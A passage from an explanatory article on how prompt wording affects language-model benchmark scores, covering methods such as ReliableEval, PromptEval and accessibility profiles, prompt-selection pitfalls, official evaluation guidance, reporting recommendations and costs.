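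In a safety test from the same study, the wording of the judges' prompts had little effect by itself, but the choice of AI judge accounted for 44% of the variance. Ordinary standard errors in the safety test and in a study of political ideology were 53% to 70% too small. The paper recommends a small pilot that varies the prompts, judges and other settings together to find out which needs more samples.

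### How many rewordings are enough?

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) counts n versions of the prompts as enough if their average score has at least a 90% chance of being within one percentage point of the average over all equivalent versions. It sets the same kind of target for the variance.

Nobody can run all equivalent versions, so the method runs 100 of them on one reference model as a stand-in. It draws many subsets of each size from the 100 and records how far their averages fall from the average of all 100. It then tests the other models with the smallest subset size that meets the target.

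If scores across prompts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s percentage points, meeting the target for the average requires roughly (1.645 × s)² versions of the prompt. That is 3 versions when s is 1, 11 when it is 2 and 68 when it is 5. Lior and colleagues found that the number needed depended on both the model and the benchmark. A small Llama model needed at least as many versions as a larger one, so testing a small model may be a safe way to estimate how many a larger one needs.

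The method can underestimate the number when it is large. A subset of 95 versions contains almost all of the 100, so the two averages must be close, even if the average of the 100 is inaccurate. With a standard deviation of 5 points across versions, the average of the 100 has a standard error of half a point.

The average can also stabilize before the evaluator has seen all of the model's answers. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models kept giving new answers to the same questions as researchers added paraphrases, up to the maximum of five.

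### PromptEval

An average score doesn't show how much lower the score can be with an unlucky prompt. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, which estimates the whole range of scores across a large set of prompt templates while running only a small part of the test.

The method comes from educational testing, where statisticians estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty from incomplete results. Here the templates take the place of the students. In its simplest form, each template has a strength θ and each question a difficulty β, and the chance of a right answer is:

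P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A template with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of a correct answer on a question with β = 0 and a 27% chance on one with β = 2. For a weaker template with θ = 0, the chances are 50% and 12%.

PromptEval first runs a small sample of template-question pairs, spread evenly across templates and questions. It then fits θ and β to the results and uses them to predict the missing marks. Each template's score is the average of its real and predicted marks. More elaborate versions also use features of the template, such as its punctuation, so that results from one template help estimate the scores of similar ones.

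On MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues could estimate the spread of scores over 100 templates with only as many answers as it takes to test two templates in full. They needed few answers to estimate the middle of the range accurately, but more to estimate the extremes. They suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what someone unfamiliar with prompting might get.

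The label for the 5th percentile is doubtful because a real novice could do much worse than the worst template. The templates varied in wording and layout but still contained the full question, whereas participants in the medical and mathematics studies often left out facts the model needed. The simplest version of PromptEval also assumes that a stronger template is stronger on every question, the same simplification as in the standard-error example.

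Among the 15 open models tested on MMLU, Llama 3 70B Instruct came first with every template when the researchers averaged over all 57 subjects. But within a single subject, most models' scores varied by around 10 points across templates.

### Accessibility profiles

PromptEval describes how a model's score varies across templates. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, look at individual questions instead. They define a question's accessibility, A, as the share of equivalent wordings that the model answers correctly. A model's accessibility profile is the set of these values for a whole benchmark. It yields two further scores for k different wordings, each averaged over the questions:

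Access@k = average of 1 − (1 − A)^k

Reliable@k = average of A^k

Access@k is the chance that at least one of the k wordings succeeds, and Reliable@k is the chance that all of them do. Two models can both average 60% accuracy across wordings if one answers 60% of the questions correctly in every wording and the rest in none, while the other answers each question correctly in 60% of wordings.

| | Average accuracy | Access@5 | Reliable@5 |
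|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent model | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Inconsistent model | 60% | 99% | 8% |

The inconsistent model is better for someone who can try five wordings and recognise a right answer, such as a programmer with an automatic test. The consistent model is safer for someone who can't check the answers, and Access@5 is of little use to them.

Faghih and colleagues measured profiles for more than twenty models on six benchmarks and found 118 pairs of models whose average accuracies were within two points of each other. In 53% of these pairs, one model was ahead on Access@5 and the other on Reliable@5. This is less surprising given that Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to twice the average accuracy, so when two models have exactly the same average, a lead on one of these measures means an equal deficit on the other. Both differences exceeded two points in only 11 of the 118 pairs.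 In the largest case, on MMLU, Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points ahead of Llama 3.1 8B on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5.

Profiles can also show changes that an ordinary score understates. Turning on reasoning mode in Qwen3 models lowered their MMLU accuracy by 3.0 points on average, but lowered the share of questions they answered correctly in every wording by 10.9 points.

The researchers checked whether random variation could explain their results. In 11 of 12 comparisons, changing a prompt's wording changed whether the model answered correctly more often than rerunning the same wording did. For example, when a Qwen model was tested on TruthfulQA, its correctness differed in 17.2% of cases between two wordings and in 6.6% between two runs of the same wording.

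GPT-4.1 mini wrote the wordings, and the calculation weights them equally. A profile therefore measures how well a model handles paraphrases, not how often its users will succeed. *Same Question, Different Answers* proposes a similar set of three figures for each benchmark: the share of questions a model gets right in every wording, its average accuracy across wordings, and the share it gets right in at least one wording.

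### The best prompt on a small sample

Choosing a prompt by testing candidates on a few dozen questions is common and unreliable. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, wrote 20 prompts for each of two benchmarks and tested them on three small open models. They repeated each test on five random samples of questions. The table shows how many times out of five the most frequent winning prompt came first.

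| Model and benchmark | 50 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 3 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 2 | 1 |
| Phi-3 mini, GSM8K | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-3 mini, MMLU | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 2 | 2 |

For Mistral on MMLU, five samples of 200 questions produced five different top-scoring prompts. Using four times as many questions hardly made the top prompt more consistent, though five samples are too few for a precise comparison. The full rankings were steadier, with an average correlation of 0.91 between samples for Phi-3 mini on GSM8K with 200 questions. Bad prompts consistently ranked low, but several good ones scored too close together to separate.

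If the top prompts are nearly equal, picking the wrong one makes little difference. The greater danger is reporting the best prompt's score on the same questions used to choose it. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each is tested on a different set of 100 questions. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 79% on average, just by luck. If every prompt is tested on the same questions, the scores tend to rise and fall together, so the exaggeration is smaller.

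An evaluation should score its chosen prompt on questions that were not used to choose it. In *TraceLLM*, a study of how to link software requirements to other documents, Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026) drew solved examples from 40% of the data, chose the prompt on another 20% and ran the final test on the remaining 40%. They criticise an earlier study in their field for designing and scoring its prompts on the same data.

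Du and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt with the highest average score minus a penalty for variation:

average − z × standard deviation / √(number of samples)

With z set to 1, this rule chose better prompts than the plain average in six of the 18 set-ups, worse ones in four, and equally good ones in eight, which is weak evidence for the rule.

An evaluator can also choose prompts whose answers stay stable when the prompt is reworded. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) found that a more accurate prompt for reading medical records was not always a more stable one. They optimised prompts both for accuracy and for a low share of answers that changed under paraphrase. The answers became more stable, sometimes with a small loss of accuracy. A hospital whose staff keep adjusting the prompt might accept that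 loss.

### What official guidance asks for

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a safety chapter for developers of the most capable models. Developers who sign it commit to state-of-the-art elicitation, including prompt engineering and retraining, that at least matches what the relevant misusers could do. This standard suits an upper estimate of danger but not a forecast of everyday use.

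The US standards agency NIST released draft guidance in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses technical staff at organisations that build, use or test AI systems. Researchers responded in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) with findings on the reliability of AI agents.

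In February, NIST published a companion report on statistics, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent, and applies this approach to 22 models on three benchmarks. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, warns that common analyses may rely on unstated assumptions, mix up different kinds of performance or get the uncertainty wrong.

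A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, treats elicitation experiments as part of designing an automated evaluation. Running them at this stage is useful because an evaluator who looks for better prompts only after a disappointing score may stop as soon as the score looks right.

### What a report should state

For others to reuse a result, they need to know:

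- what the result is meant to show: a ceiling, typical use or a comparison;
- the exact model version, with its settings for randomness, reasoning effort, tools and length of reply;
- every prompt in full, including system instructions and the examples in their order;
- how the harness turned replies into marks, and how many replies were refusals or unreadable;
- who or what wrote the prompts, how many they tried, and on which questions they chose among them;
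- the number of prompts, questions and repeated runs, and how much the score varied with each;
- the mark for every question under every prompt, where the evaluator can publish it.

With the last item, readers can recalculate the score for the prompts or questions that resemble their own.

If a company tests a model for its help desk and reports only that it scores 78%, the result is of little use to anyone else. The company could make it reusable by reporting that the model averaged 71%, with a standard error of 2.1 points, over ten prompts drawn at random from customers' requests. It could also explain that the 78% came from the prompt that scored best out of 50 on a separate set of 200 questions. Another company could then use the 71% if its customers write similar requests, or the 78% as a sign of what tuning might achieve.

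### What these methods cost

| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Dividing the questions among ten prompts | No extra answers from the model |
| PromptEval with a hundred or more templates | Two to four ordinary evaluations |
| ReliableEval | 100 versions on a reference model, then the required number on each model tested |
| Three prompts and three AI judges in the safety test | Nine times the cost of one prompt and one judge, for a 49% smaller standard error |
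| Five prompts, three judges and eight repeats in the same test | 120 times the cost of one prompt and one judge, for a further 5% reduction |
| Six optimisers on eight models in the chess study | About $800 |

Both multiples for the safety test are relative to a design with one prompt, one judge and no repeats. The largest design costs 5 × 3 × 8 = 120 times as much as that baseline, but a design costing nine times as much achieved nearly all of the same benefit.

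The chess study was cheap to run because a program could mark the moves and most models replied briefly. Evaluating open-ended answers costs more. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, followed the ReliableEval approach and used up to ten versions of each question. Its 222 questions became 2,131 prompts per model, which produced 36,227 answers in total, and two AI judges marked every answer.

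Evaluators can save money by repeating only the judgements that might change with the prompt's wording. Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise items on which an AI judge would give the same verdict whatever the wording. Using it reduced the average number of judge calls from five per item to 1.99.

None of these savings apply to studies in which people write their own prompts. The Oxford medical trial needed 1,298 participants to test three models on ten scenarios. Testing a new model would require new participants, because people may prompt it differently.
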